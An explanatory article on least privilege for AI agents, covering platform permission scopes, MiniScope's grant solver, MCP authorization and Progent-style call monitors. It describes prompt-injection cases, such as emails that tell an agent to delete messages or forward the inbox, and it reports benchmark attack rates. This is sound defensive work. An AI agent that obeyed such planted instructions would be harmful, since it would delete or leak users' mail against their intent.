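# Least privilege and confinement for software agents under platform-defined permissions

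## How platform permissions limit what an operator can forbid

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. Confinement means preventing a program that handles secret data from passing it to anyone unauthorized. Both ideas date from the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer. They have become newly important with software agents, which choose and carry out actions for someone. Since about 2023, these agents have often used a language model to choose the actions. Agents frequently work on systems that belong to other companies, where an operator can restrict them only with the permissions those companies offer, unless it adds controls of its own.

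An accounting firm might want a software agent to read client mail and draft replies, which the staff then check and send. The firm is the operator, the person or organization that deploys the agent and wants to restrict it. The mail service is the platform, which holds the mailbox, defines the permissions and checks them. An operation is a kind of action that the platform exposes, such as "send mail", and a call is one use of an operation with its arguments, such as "send this text to Bob". The firm wants the agent to read and draft, but never to delete a message or send one on its own. It can impose exactly these limits only if the mail service's permissions allow it, and the service's engineers did not write those permissions with this firm in mind.

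The firm has reason to care because its agent reads email from strangers. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, that an inbox is both a resource the agent needs authority to read and a source of hostile instructions, since anyone can put commands to the agent in a message, which security researchers call prompt injection. They also distinguish the operator from the human user, here a member of staff. A user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and an operator may expose tools that a given user has no right to use. The operator is responsible for the agent's conduct, but it does not write the permissions when the agent runs on someone else's platform.

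### The access matrix and the reference monitor

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described access control as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a domain, a context in which a program runs with certain powers, and each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file or another process. Each cell lists the domain's access attributes for that object, such as "read" or "write". In Lampson's figure, domain 1 owns file 1 and can read and write it, while domains 2 and 3 can only read it. When a program tries to read a file, the file-handling program checks the cell for that program's domain and the file, and refuses if "read" is missing.

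Lampson treated the choice of objects as a matter of convention, and his underlying system attached no meaning to any attribute except "owner". Whoever wrote the file handler therefore decided what "read" covered. Similarly, an operator on a modern platform may fill in its agent's row of the access matrix, but the platform's engineers chose the columns and the possible cell entries. Those entries and the rules for combining them make up the platform's permission vocabulary.

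Some component has to consult the matrix each time a program acts. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized uses. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough to analyze and test completely. Commercial systems of the day met none of these requirements. On Honeywell's HIS 635, a hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but the operating system's supervisor worked on the user's behalf with that check switched off. The supervisor could not serve as the reference monitor either, because outsiders had repeatedly broken into it and, with its supporting software, it ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to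 examine completely.

On a mail service, the provider builds and runs the reference monitor, so neither the agent nor the operator controls it. The accounting firm can change the entries that the monitor checks, but it cannot add a distinction that the monitor doesn't already make.

Most platforms give an agent no permissions at first. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default denial in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under the name "fail-safe defaults". They reasoned that designers make mistakes. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to block something legitimate, and a user soon complains. If a system allows everything except a list of exclusions, a mistake tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. Microsoft follows this rule for Graph, its programming interface to mail and other business data, where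 an app gets no data until a user or an administrator grants it a permission.

Under default denial, an operator forbids an action by leaving out the permissions that would allow it. To prevent deletion, for example, the operator grants no permission that allows it, rather than writing an explicit rule against it.

### Least privilege and its unit of measure

Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles also contains the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued mainly that a program with few privileges can do little damage through an accident or error, and that investigators have fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They compared the rule to the military practice of "need-to-know".

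The principle of least privilege assumes a set of privileges to choose from, but does not specify how finely they divide the possible actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a paper mainly about which rules a monitor can enforce, Schneider remarked that operating-system abstractions are "a coarse basis for prescribing 'minimum access'". Security policies that use these abstractions often only approximate what their writers wanted. Schneider had files and processes in mind, but the remark also applies to a mail service with a handful of permissions.

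Excess authority, meaning whatever an agent may do beyond what its task needs, arises both when operators grant more than they have to and when platforms offer nothing narrower. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. A figure like that includes both kinds of excess. Stricter administration would remove some of the unused permissions, but the excess that comes from the platform's set of permissions remains even when the operator makes no mistakes.

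### Permission and authority

So far, permission has meant what an agent may do directly. Miller and Shapiro distinguished it from authority in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). Authority covers every effect an agent can cause, including through others. Suppose Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies, he still has authority to read the file, and no rule of the system has been broken. His authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behavior. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires the least permission or the least authority, and they considered the difference enormous.

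This distinction can work against the accounting firm or in its favor. Suppose its agent can write drafts but has no permission to send, and a clerk sends everything in the drafts folder each evening without reading it. The agent then has authority to send mail through the clerk. Alternatively, the firm might give the send permission to a small program of its own that passes on only some of the agent's requests. The agent's authority would then be narrower than any permission on the platform's list. Miller and Shapiro stressed this second possibility because earlier analyses covered only the arrangement of permissions and so missed the limits that well-behaved intermediaries can add.

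Two Unix commands for copying a file show how a platform's design can determine the minimum authority a program needs. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to `cp`, which has to open the files itself and so must be able to read and write any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same result, but the user's shell opens the files first and passes `cat` only the two open file descriptors. Both programs normally run with all the user's authority, but only `cat` would work as well without it. Nobody can usefully apply least privilege to `cp` while it receives only file names.

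Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it might eventually do. The simpler model below counts only permissions, so it covers what an agent can do directly but leaves out what others might do on its behalf.

### Scopes and tokens

Web platforms commonly grant permissions, called scopes, through OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft revision of the standard, a program requests access to someone's resources and receives an access token from an authorization server. The token represents specific terms of access, such as a scope and a lifetime, and the program presents it instead of the owner's credentials. In an example from the IETF's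 2021 draft, a printing service fetches a customer's protected photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer approves the access with a server that the site trusts, and the printing service never sees the password.

In OAuth, the authorization server defines the scopes, so a program requesting access cannot invent a narrower one. Datacadamia, a technical reference site, reproduces the rule that each scope in a request adds a further range of access. An operator can therefore allow more access by adding scopes, but cannot use one scope to remove access that another grants.

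The tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, observe that the server therefore cannot distinguish one use of a token from any other use that the scope permits. In their example, a user tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the bank has no record that the user wanted only one transfer, of $100, to Bob.

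### Footprints and grants

A small amount of set theory makes these limits exact. Let M(p) be the footprint of a permission p, the set of operations that p allows. A grant F is the set of permissions that an agent actually holds, and its footprint A(F) is the union of the footprints of its members:

A(F) = ⋃ M(p), taken over all p in F.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) applies this model to the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and the tables fit it well. For each API method, Google lists the scopes that authorize it, and any one of them is enough. Of the 23,603 methods that need a scope, 46% accept more than one. Microsoft's table records no call that needs two permissions together, so Xu also treated each Microsoft permission as sufficient alone. If some calls on a platform did need two permissions at once, taking the union of what each permission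 allows alone would misstate what a grant allows.

A task T is also a set of operations. A grant is sufficient for T if its footprint contains all of T. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that is a proper subset of its own. The excess authority is the number of operations in A(F) that are not in T.

Let D be the set of operations that the operator wants to allow, and suppose it wants to forbid everything else. If the platform accepts only positive grants, the operator can express D exactly only when D is a union of permission footprints. To check this, the operator can find every permission whose footprint lies wholly inside D and compare the union of those footprints with D. If the two are equal, granting those permissions allows exactly D. If the union is smaller, no set of permissions matches D, because every other permission allows at least one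 operation outside it. The operator must then either grant less than D and lose something it wanted the agent to do, or cover D with a wider grant and allow something it wanted to forbid.

### A mail service with three permissions

Suppose that the accounting firm's mail service has six operations: list, read, draft, delete, send and set forwarding. It offers three permissions:

- mail.read = {list, read}
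- mail.modify = {list, read, draft, delete}
- mail.full = all six operations

Six operations form 2⁶ = 64 possible sets, counting the empty one. Three permissions allow 2³ = 8 selections, but the permissions nest, so adding a narrower one to a wider one changes nothing. Only four different footprints remain: the empty set and the three sets above. An operator who wants any of the other 60 cannot have it. (A platform that accepted deny rules would offer more, but this one takes positive grants only.)

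The firm's agent needs {read, draft} to read a message and draft a reply. The minimal grant that covers both is mail.modify, which also allows listing and deletion. The firm wanted to prevent both sending and deletion, but this grant prevents only sending. The agent can still empty the mailbox, and the firm cannot prevent this with the platform's permissions without giving up the drafts.

The problem is worse for a second task, in which the firm wants a program to send one finished report to one address each month. The task needs only {send}, but the only permission that covers sending is mail.full, which also lets the program list, read, draft and delete mail and set up forwarding. Forwarding is perhaps the most dangerous of these, since a forwarding rule could keep copying incoming mail to an outsider after the program has stopped running.

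The excess goes beyond the five surplus operations. The footprint of mail.full contains "send", and therefore every possible call to it, with any text, to any address, any number of times. The firm wanted only one call. The same problem applies to Sharma and colleagues' bank transfer, and would remain even if the bank offered a permission for transfers only. That permission would include no surplus operations, but it would still allow every transfer except those the bank refuses on other grounds.

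To forbid an operation, an operator must withhold every permission that covers it. The agent then also loses any other operations that only those permissions allow.

| Operation to forbid | Permissions to withhold | Widest grant left | Other operations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | all three | none | read, draft, delete, send, set forwarding |
| read | all three | none | list, draft, delete, send, set forwarding |
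| draft | mail.modify, mail.full | mail.read | delete, send, set forwarding |
| delete | mail.modify, mail.full | mail.read | draft, send, set forwarding |
| send | mail.full | mail.modify | set forwarding |
| set forwarding | mail.full | mail.modify | send |

A firm cannot forbid any operation in the table without also forbidding others. If it forbids deletion, the agent can no longer create drafts, and to prevent the agent from creating forwarding rules, the firm must also prevent it from sending email.

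Real mail services divide permissions differently, and some divide them more finely. Google publishes 14 scopes for Gmail, including one that covers only sending, so the monthly report would require far less access there than in the example. But every Gmail scope whose description mentions drafts or composing also covers sending. If an agent needs to read and draft on Gmail, its operator can withhold permission to delete received mail by combining the read-only and compose scopes, but cannot withhold permission to send.

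Microsoft's vocabulary has the opposite gap. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, a permission for a user's own and shared mail, lets an app create, read, update and delete messages but not send them, much like mail.modify. Microsoft's mail permissions also nest. A Microsoft program manager explained on the company's community site that the newer Mail-Advanced permissions include everything in Mail.ReadWrite, which includes everything in Mail.Read. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a post on the same site, the developer poiuytrez (2021) wanted only to create messages in a mailbox, found that this required Mail.ReadWrite, and called the permission "way too large". The developer asked for a separate Mail.Write and cited Gmail's narrower scope for inserting messages as a precedent, but the post drew no comments.

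The accounting firm's rule was "read and draft, never delete or send". With these scopes, the firm could enforce the ban on deleting client mail at Google and the ban on sending at Microsoft, but it could not enforce both bans at either company.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered users who want a restriction that the standard facilities do not provide, such as allowing access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, access only to the average of the data, or changes only when two people agree. They proposed the protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can access the data directly, so everyone else must go through them. This let users program any form of control over objects they had created. The firm did not create the mail service and cannot install programs inside it, so it must put the extra control elsewhere or do without.

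*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that most current work on agents places restrictions outside the language model. Proposals differ on where to put them. The simplest approach is for the operator to find the smallest sufficient grant that the platform offers, and systems such as MiniScope derive permission hierarchies for this purpose. Others would put the operator's own monitor in front of the platform, so that a tool such as Progent can check each call against rules that the platform's permissions can't express. Sharma and colleagues would replace scopes by having each server authorize the user's task and accept only the calls that the task implies. Information-flow controls would let the agent keep its operations but restrict where the data it has read can go.

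## The case for choosing the smallest grant the platform offers

When an operator restricts its agent through the platform's own permissions, the platform checks each call against the permissions granted to the agent's token and refuses anything outside them. Nothing the agent writes affects the decision. A hostile email might trick the accounting firm's agent into trying to send client files to a stranger, but the mail service will refuse if the token doesn't cover sending. An instruction in the agent's prompt offers no such assurance, and Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 warns operators not to rely on prompts where they need hard authorization boundaries.

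The operator also has no extra component to build and defend. If the firm put its own monitor in front of the mail service, it would have to meet Anderson's requirements itself and make sure that the agent had no other route to the mailbox. The platform's own check covers every route because every route ends at the platform. A small grant also limits the damage from theft, since someone who steals a read-only token can only read, whereas someone who steals a broad token can bypass the operator's monitor by calling the platform directly.

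Choosing a smaller grant can also remove much excess authority without any change to the platform. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as only reading mail but requested permissions covering 50 of Gmail's API methods, including some that modify and delete mail. Permissions covering 32 methods would have been enough, and Claude's Gmail connector requested exactly those. ChatGPT's connector for Notion, a note-taking service, requested access to 32 methods when a grant covering 13 would have been enough.

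### How MiniScope computes a grant

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to find the smallest grant automatically. It uses each service's public documentation to tabulate the API methods and the scopes that authorize them, then works out each scope's footprint from that table. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if its footprint lies strictly inside the other's.

A scope's name is a poor guide to how many methods it allows. In Google Calendar, *events.readonly* sounds broader than *events.owned.readonly*, but it allows fewer methods. Counting methods, however, ignores which data a scope exposes. The Calendar scopes for reading public events and for reading events the user owns allow the same methods, so MiniScope treats them as equal, although a user may care a great deal which events an agent can read.

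MiniScope's hierarchy is also only as accurate as the services' documentation. Zhu and colleagues found that Microsoft's Mail.Read does not sit below Mail.ReadWrite in the hierarchy, although Microsoft's program manager said that Mail.ReadWrite includes everything in Mail.Read. If a service's documentation omits a method that a scope allows, MiniScope will underestimate the access that scope grants.

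When a user makes a request, the agent draws up a plan of the API calls it intends to make. MiniScope then has to find scopes that cover the plan. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the narrowest grant overall, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods have more than one path through the hierarchy. MiniScope therefore solves an integer linear program, an optimization problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the grant includes the scope and 0 if not. The program is to

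minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), taken over all scopes v,

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 for each call in the plan, taken over the scopes v that allow that call.

Each scope has a weight based on the number of methods it allows. In the mail service with three scopes, mail.read would have a weight of 2, mail.modify 4 and mail.full 6. Suppose a plan is to read a message and draft a reply. All three scopes allow reading, but only mail.modify and mail.full allow drafting. The lowest-weight solution is therefore mail.modify alone, with a weight of 4.

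This sum can go wrong when scopes overlap. Suppose a different mail service offers {list, read}, {list, draft} and {list, send}, along with a broad permission {list, read, draft, send, delete}. A plan to read, draft and send could use the three narrow permissions, which together allow four operations. But the program counts "list" three times, for a total cost of 6, so it chooses the broad permission, which has a cost of 5 and lets the agent delete mail. Counting each operation in the combined footprint once would fix this, and Zhu and colleagues' design accepts other cost models. Some tasks also have several minimal grants, none of which contains another, and the program then chooses between them by cost.

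MiniScope next shows the user any scopes that the agent doesn't already hold. The user can refuse each one or allow it once, for the current session, or always. After approval, the agent receives a session token instead of the user's real credentials. A permission checker intercepts each call and forwards it with the real credentials only if it falls within what the user has approved.

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The agent requests read-only access and opens the message, which contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. A user who expected only a reply can see that something is wrong and refuse, but refusing also stops the reply.

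MiniScope computes the smallest grant for the agent's plan, not for the user's request. A manipulated agent, or one that picks a needlessly powerful tool, will submit a plan that needs more than the request does, so the protection depends on the user noticing the excess. MiniScope also gives the user final authority over permissions. If the accounting firm doesn't want a clerk to be able to approve sending, it would have to set a limit that the clerk can't raise.

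### What the tests of MiniScope found

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack, Outlook and Zoom, which offered between 32 and 247 methods each. They had no requests from real users, so they had a language model write some, ranging from requests that needed one method to requests that spanned three services. They then gave five language models the same plans and permission tables and asked each model to choose the least-privileged permissions.

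GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the optimal grant for 70–83% of requests, and two open models for only 20–34%. Errors were most common where the hierarchy was deep, as in Google Calendar, and where a request involved several services. On average, the models' grants allowed 1.03 to 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the kind of request. MiniScope's own solution was the standard of comparison, so no model could score better than it, and newer models may well do better than these did. But there is little reason to use a language model for this step when an exact method is faster. For requests that spanned several services, an agent took 4.91 seconds with no controls, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.5 when a language model chose the scopes.

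MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time users spend on approvals. To estimate the burden of approvals, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with users of varying caution. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests. One user, simulated by a language model, received a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about each method separately. No people took part, so the simulation can't show how carefully anyone would read the prompts.

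MiniScope loses part of the advantage of platform permissions because its checker, which holds the user's real credentials and decides which calls go through, is one more component to secure. An operator could avoid this by using only the solver and requesting a platform token limited to the scopes it computes. Neither arrangement stops an agent from misusing a scope it already has. An agent with permission to send a Slack message can send a different message to a different person than the user intended, and Zhu and colleagues leave checks on a call's arguments as an optional extension.

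### Requesting scopes as the need arises

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that servers start an agent with a few low-risk scopes for reading and discovering tools, and request more only when the agent first attempts something that needs it.

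The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client, the program that connects the agent to a server, obtains permissions. The client first makes a request without a token. The server rejects it and can list the scopes required, which the client asks the user to authorize. If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error listing the missing scopes. The client requests a token with more scopes and retries the call. GitHub's MCP server works this way for people who sign in through OAuth, according to Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of GitHub's documentation. For users with an older type of token, the server instead hides the tools that the token's scopes don't cover (GitHub, 2026).

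Several features of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can make the grant larger than this advice suggests. If a server's first refusal names no scopes, the client requests every scope the server lists. The MCP guidance explains that general-purpose clients rarely know enough about a service to choose, so the decision is left to the authorization server and the user. This works only if the server lists a basic set, and the guidance calls publishing every possible scope a common mistake. It also recommends that servers ask for related scopes together, which saves the user some prompts but grants permissions before the agent needs them. Authorization is also optional in MCP, so a server may not use scopes at all.

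Granting scopes one at a time caused another problem. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, from the software company WunderGraph, describes a server that followed the security advice and named only the scopes each operation needed. The client replaced its old scopes with the new ones, so it kept losing permissions it still needed and entered an endless loop of requests. The July 2026 version of MCP tells clients to request their earlier scopes along with the new ones. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need further privileges as new information arrives. The change prevents the loop, but the grant now grows with each new kind of operation, so a long task may end with the kind of broad token that the advice was meant to avoid.

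### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Cloud providers give operators further ways to limit a grant. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose, instead of having it share an account with other programs. The operator can then see in the logs which agent acted and shut it down without disrupting anything else. The agent's roles should match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket. If a job briefly needs more access, the operator should grant a temporary role that expires when the work is done.

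Microsoft describes how grants otherwise tend to grow. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access, often more than the job requires, and rarely reduces it later. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* similarly warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an access error without investigating whether the access is legitimate. MCP clients also respond to access errors by requesting more permissions, so the user has to judge whether the access is legitimate before approving it.

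AWS lets an operator limit an agent at several levels. The agent's program runs under a role, and a permission boundary sets the maximum permissions for that role, even if someone later changes the role's own policy. For each task, the operator can issue temporary credentials with a session policy that allows only what the task requires. AWS recommends that these credentials last between 15 and 60 minutes. Conditions can also restrict access to certain regions, networks, labeled resources or periods of time. Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to program a restriction on hours themselves, but AWS now has one built in.

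Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief or a manipulated agent can act, but not what either can do in that time. An agent with mail.modify could empty a mailbox well within 15 minutes. Choosing the smallest grant on each platform also leaves unchecked what the grants allow together. Microsoft points out that an agent may seem harmless on each system it uses, such as a mailbox or a code repository, yet be able to combine data and actions in ways that nobody approved. MiniScope has the same weakness because it solves for each service separately.

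### GitHub's broad scope and its fine-grained tokens

All these methods depend on the platform offering a suitable permission. GitHub, which hosts software projects in repositories, long lacked one for a very common task, reading private code without changing it. Suppose an operator wants an agent to read the code in a private repository and report possible bugs. If the agent connects as an OAuth app, it needs a scope named `repo`, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to public and private repositories. This scope lets the agent read and write code, and also manage collaborators, webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems) and some of an organization's projects and team memberships. GitHub offers narrower scopes for other purposes, such as commit statuses, and a separate scope for deleting repositories. But GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms that an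 operator cannot give an OAuth app read-only access to source code.

The same restriction applied to personal access tokens, which developers create for scripts to use in place of a password. *Classic token*, a setup page for the security tool OpenSSF Scorecard, warns that an older-type token needs write permission because of the limits of GitHub's permission model. A flaw in an automated workflow could then let an outsider extract a token that can change the code. GitHub's older permissions didn't include a read-only option here, so using a solver or a short-lived session couldn't have produced a read-only grant.

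GitHub (2022) responded with fine-grained tokens, which offer more than 50 permissions, most with separate levels for reading and writing. An operator can limit a token to a single repository, or let it read a project's issues (its bug reports and requests) but not its code. The operator can therefore give the bug-finding agent read-only access to one repository and no access to other private ones. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* notes that every token can still read all public repositories, and that write permission always includes read permission.

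Operators who favor platform permissions can cite this history in response to the objection that the permissions are too coarse. GitHub fixed much of the problem, and other platforms have done the same. GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations* lists separate permissions for downloading and pushing code. GitLab made fine-grained personal access tokens generally available in 2026, according to its *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens*, with an assistant that suggests permissions when a user describes a workflow. Once a platform makes such a change, every operator can use it without building anything.

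The change can take years, however. GitHub introduced its new tokens as a public beta in October 2022 and fully supported them only in March 2025, according to its *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025). Some organizations waited until then because they feared breaking changes. In 2022 GitHub planned to let one token cover several organizations before that release, but its documentation still lists this as a gap. Fine-grained tokens also can't yet reach GitHub's package service or its Checks API, through which programs report test results. GitHub intends to close these gaps. Meanwhile, operators who need those functions may have to use an older token, which reaches every repository its owner can. Administrators can at least set a maximum lifetime of 1 to 366 days for either type, according to GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained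 PATs* (2024).

The accounting firm is still waiting for such a change, because only its mail provider can add a permission that allows reading and drafting but not sending or deleting.

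## The case for a monitor between agent and platform

The accounting firm can put its own monitor between the agent and the mail service without waiting for the mail provider to change its permissions. The monitor would inspect each call before it takes effect and refuse those the firm has ruled out. Microsoft's permissions don't let the firm allow drafting without also allowing deletion, but the firm could request Mail.ReadWrite and have the monitor pass on only the calls that read or draft. At Google, it could request the read-only and compose scopes and have the monitor refuse every call that sends mail.

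A call now takes effect only if both the platform and the monitor allow it. If C(F) is the set of calls that a grant F allows, and P is the set that the monitor's policy allows, the agent can make the calls in

C(F) ∩ P.

The operator can therefore take any sufficient grant and remove the permissions that aren't needed. Because P contains calls rather than operations, the operator can also allow some uses of an operation and block others.

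### One call from proposal to platform

A language model cannot send an email by itself. It produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software around the model carries the request out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* places the controls between the request and its execution, because the model has no other way to affect the outside world. Surapani and colleagues likewise want systems to authorize each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

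If the firm's agent proposes to send the April report to a client, the monitor must first identify which agent is making the call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at the data company Redpanda. The system that runs the agent supplies the agent's identity separately from the call's arguments, because an agent that could state its own identity could escape the rules written for it. A component called a connector then translates the call into an operation and a resource in the policy's terms. The monitor checks these and the call's arguments against the policy. If the policy limits the number or order of calls, the monitor also checks the record of past calls. It can refuse the call, allow it, or hold it until a person decides.

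If the monitor allows the call, a proxy verifies the agent's identity, obtains a short-lived credential for that one call, and attaches it to the outgoing request. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this arrangement in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. The agent never sees the credential, so it cannot reveal it in response to a hostile email. For services that accept only permanent keys, a proxy is the only way to keep the key from the agent.

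The mail service receives an ordinary authorized request and sends the report. Its response returns by the same route. Millstone and colleagues' monitor can remove records or fields from a response before the agent reads it.

### A rule for one address

The firm's monthly report task needed permission to send to a single address, but the example mail service offered only mail.full. Suppose the agent's tool for sending is `send_email`, with arguments for the recipient, copies, blind copies and text. In the notation of Progent, a monitor for AI agents, the firm could write:

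`allow send_email when { to == "reports@client.example" and cc.length == 0 and bcc.length == 0 }`

The last two conditions stop the agent from copying the message to a stranger. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so this single rule also keeps the agent from reading, deleting or forwarding messages, even though the token behind the monitor permits all three.

Rules like this can check only what appears in a call's arguments. If the mail service also had an operation that sent an existing draft by its number, the recipient's address would not appear in the call, and no condition on `to` could check it. Default denial would block that operation until someone wrote a rule for it, and that person would have to notice that the call omits the recipient.

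The rule also allows any number of messages, while the firm wanted one a month. Enforcing that limit requires a record of past calls. Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, excludes loops and stateful operations to keep decisions fast and policies easy to analyze, so a Cedar rule alone cannot count messages. Millstone and colleagues point to Dogwood, a language derived from Cedar that can check earlier events and totals over a period. Neither language solves a third problem, which is that the rule restricts where the message goes but not what it contains. A manipulated agent could still send one client's tax return to another client's address.

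### How Progent checks calls and policy changes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, which can compare numbers, test membership of a list, check an array's length or match a text pattern. For each call, Progent checks that tool's "forbid" rules first. If none applies, it looks for an "allow" rule whose conditions hold, and blocks the call if it finds none. The decision does not use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result. After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

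Few operators could write a separate policy for every request, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's task and revise it as the agent learns more. The revisions are the risky part, because the model drafting them reads the same emails and web pages that may contain hostile instructions. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, the revision is a narrowing if

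A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent checks a policy change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ would allow and the current policy P would refuse. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls cannot grow between approvals.

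In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding three tools, which the solver flags as an expansion. After approval, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the next revision narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver flags another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

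The solver cannot distinguish the two expansions because both add tools in response to something the agent read. The approver has to recognize which one serves the user.

Progent also accepts fixed rules that hold for every task. These give the accounting firm something MiniScope lacked, a limit that a clerk can't raise:

`forbid send_email when { not (to == "reports@client.example") }`

The firm would need an explicit prohibition like this one, with similar rules for copies. If the fixed rules don't cover a call, Progent passes it to the task's own policy, which might allow it.

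### What the tests of Progent found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an unprotected agent and 1.0% with Progent, while the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

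These results provide little evidence about the solver, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's warnings blocked nothing. The protection came from the policies that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote for each task. The first policy alone, drafted before the agent had read any outside data, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a reviewer checked the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never approve unrestricted payments or a malicious address. Only 6% of policy revisions were expansions, which keeps the reviewer's workload small.

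A tool filter, which removes irrelevant tools before the agent starts but does not check arguments, let more attacks through than Progent and blocked more legitimate work. This result supports the central claim for monitors, that checking arguments achieves something that choosing among whole operations cannot. The Progent evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different legitimate hotel, because a call to book the wrong hotel falls within what the task requires. Progent does not address such attacks, or attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

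*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism in an earlier version of Progent to relax the policy. The solver now prevents this from happening silently, unless the operator approves expansions automatically. The paper also calls handwritten policies error-prone, and the solver cannot help with a policy that was too broad from the start.

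### Extending the checks to web pages

Progent's rules apply to tools with named arguments, so they don't cover an agent that clicks through pages in a browser. Shi and colleagues leave graphical interfaces to future work. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) handles both kinds of agent by attaching permissions to resources instead of tools. An operator might grant "read" for June 2026 in a calendar. When the agent calls the calendar's programming interface, AC4A works out from the arguments which dates the call would touch and allows it only if the agent may read all of them. When the agent opens the calendar in a browser, AC4A hides the parts of the page that the permission doesn't include. The same permission applies by either route, whereas a Progent condition on one tool doesn't restrict a second tool that reaches the same data.

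Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. In the calendar, an agent with read access to June could see that month but not July, and the button for saving a new event stayed covered. The scenarios were staged, and the researchers did not measure attack success or lost work.

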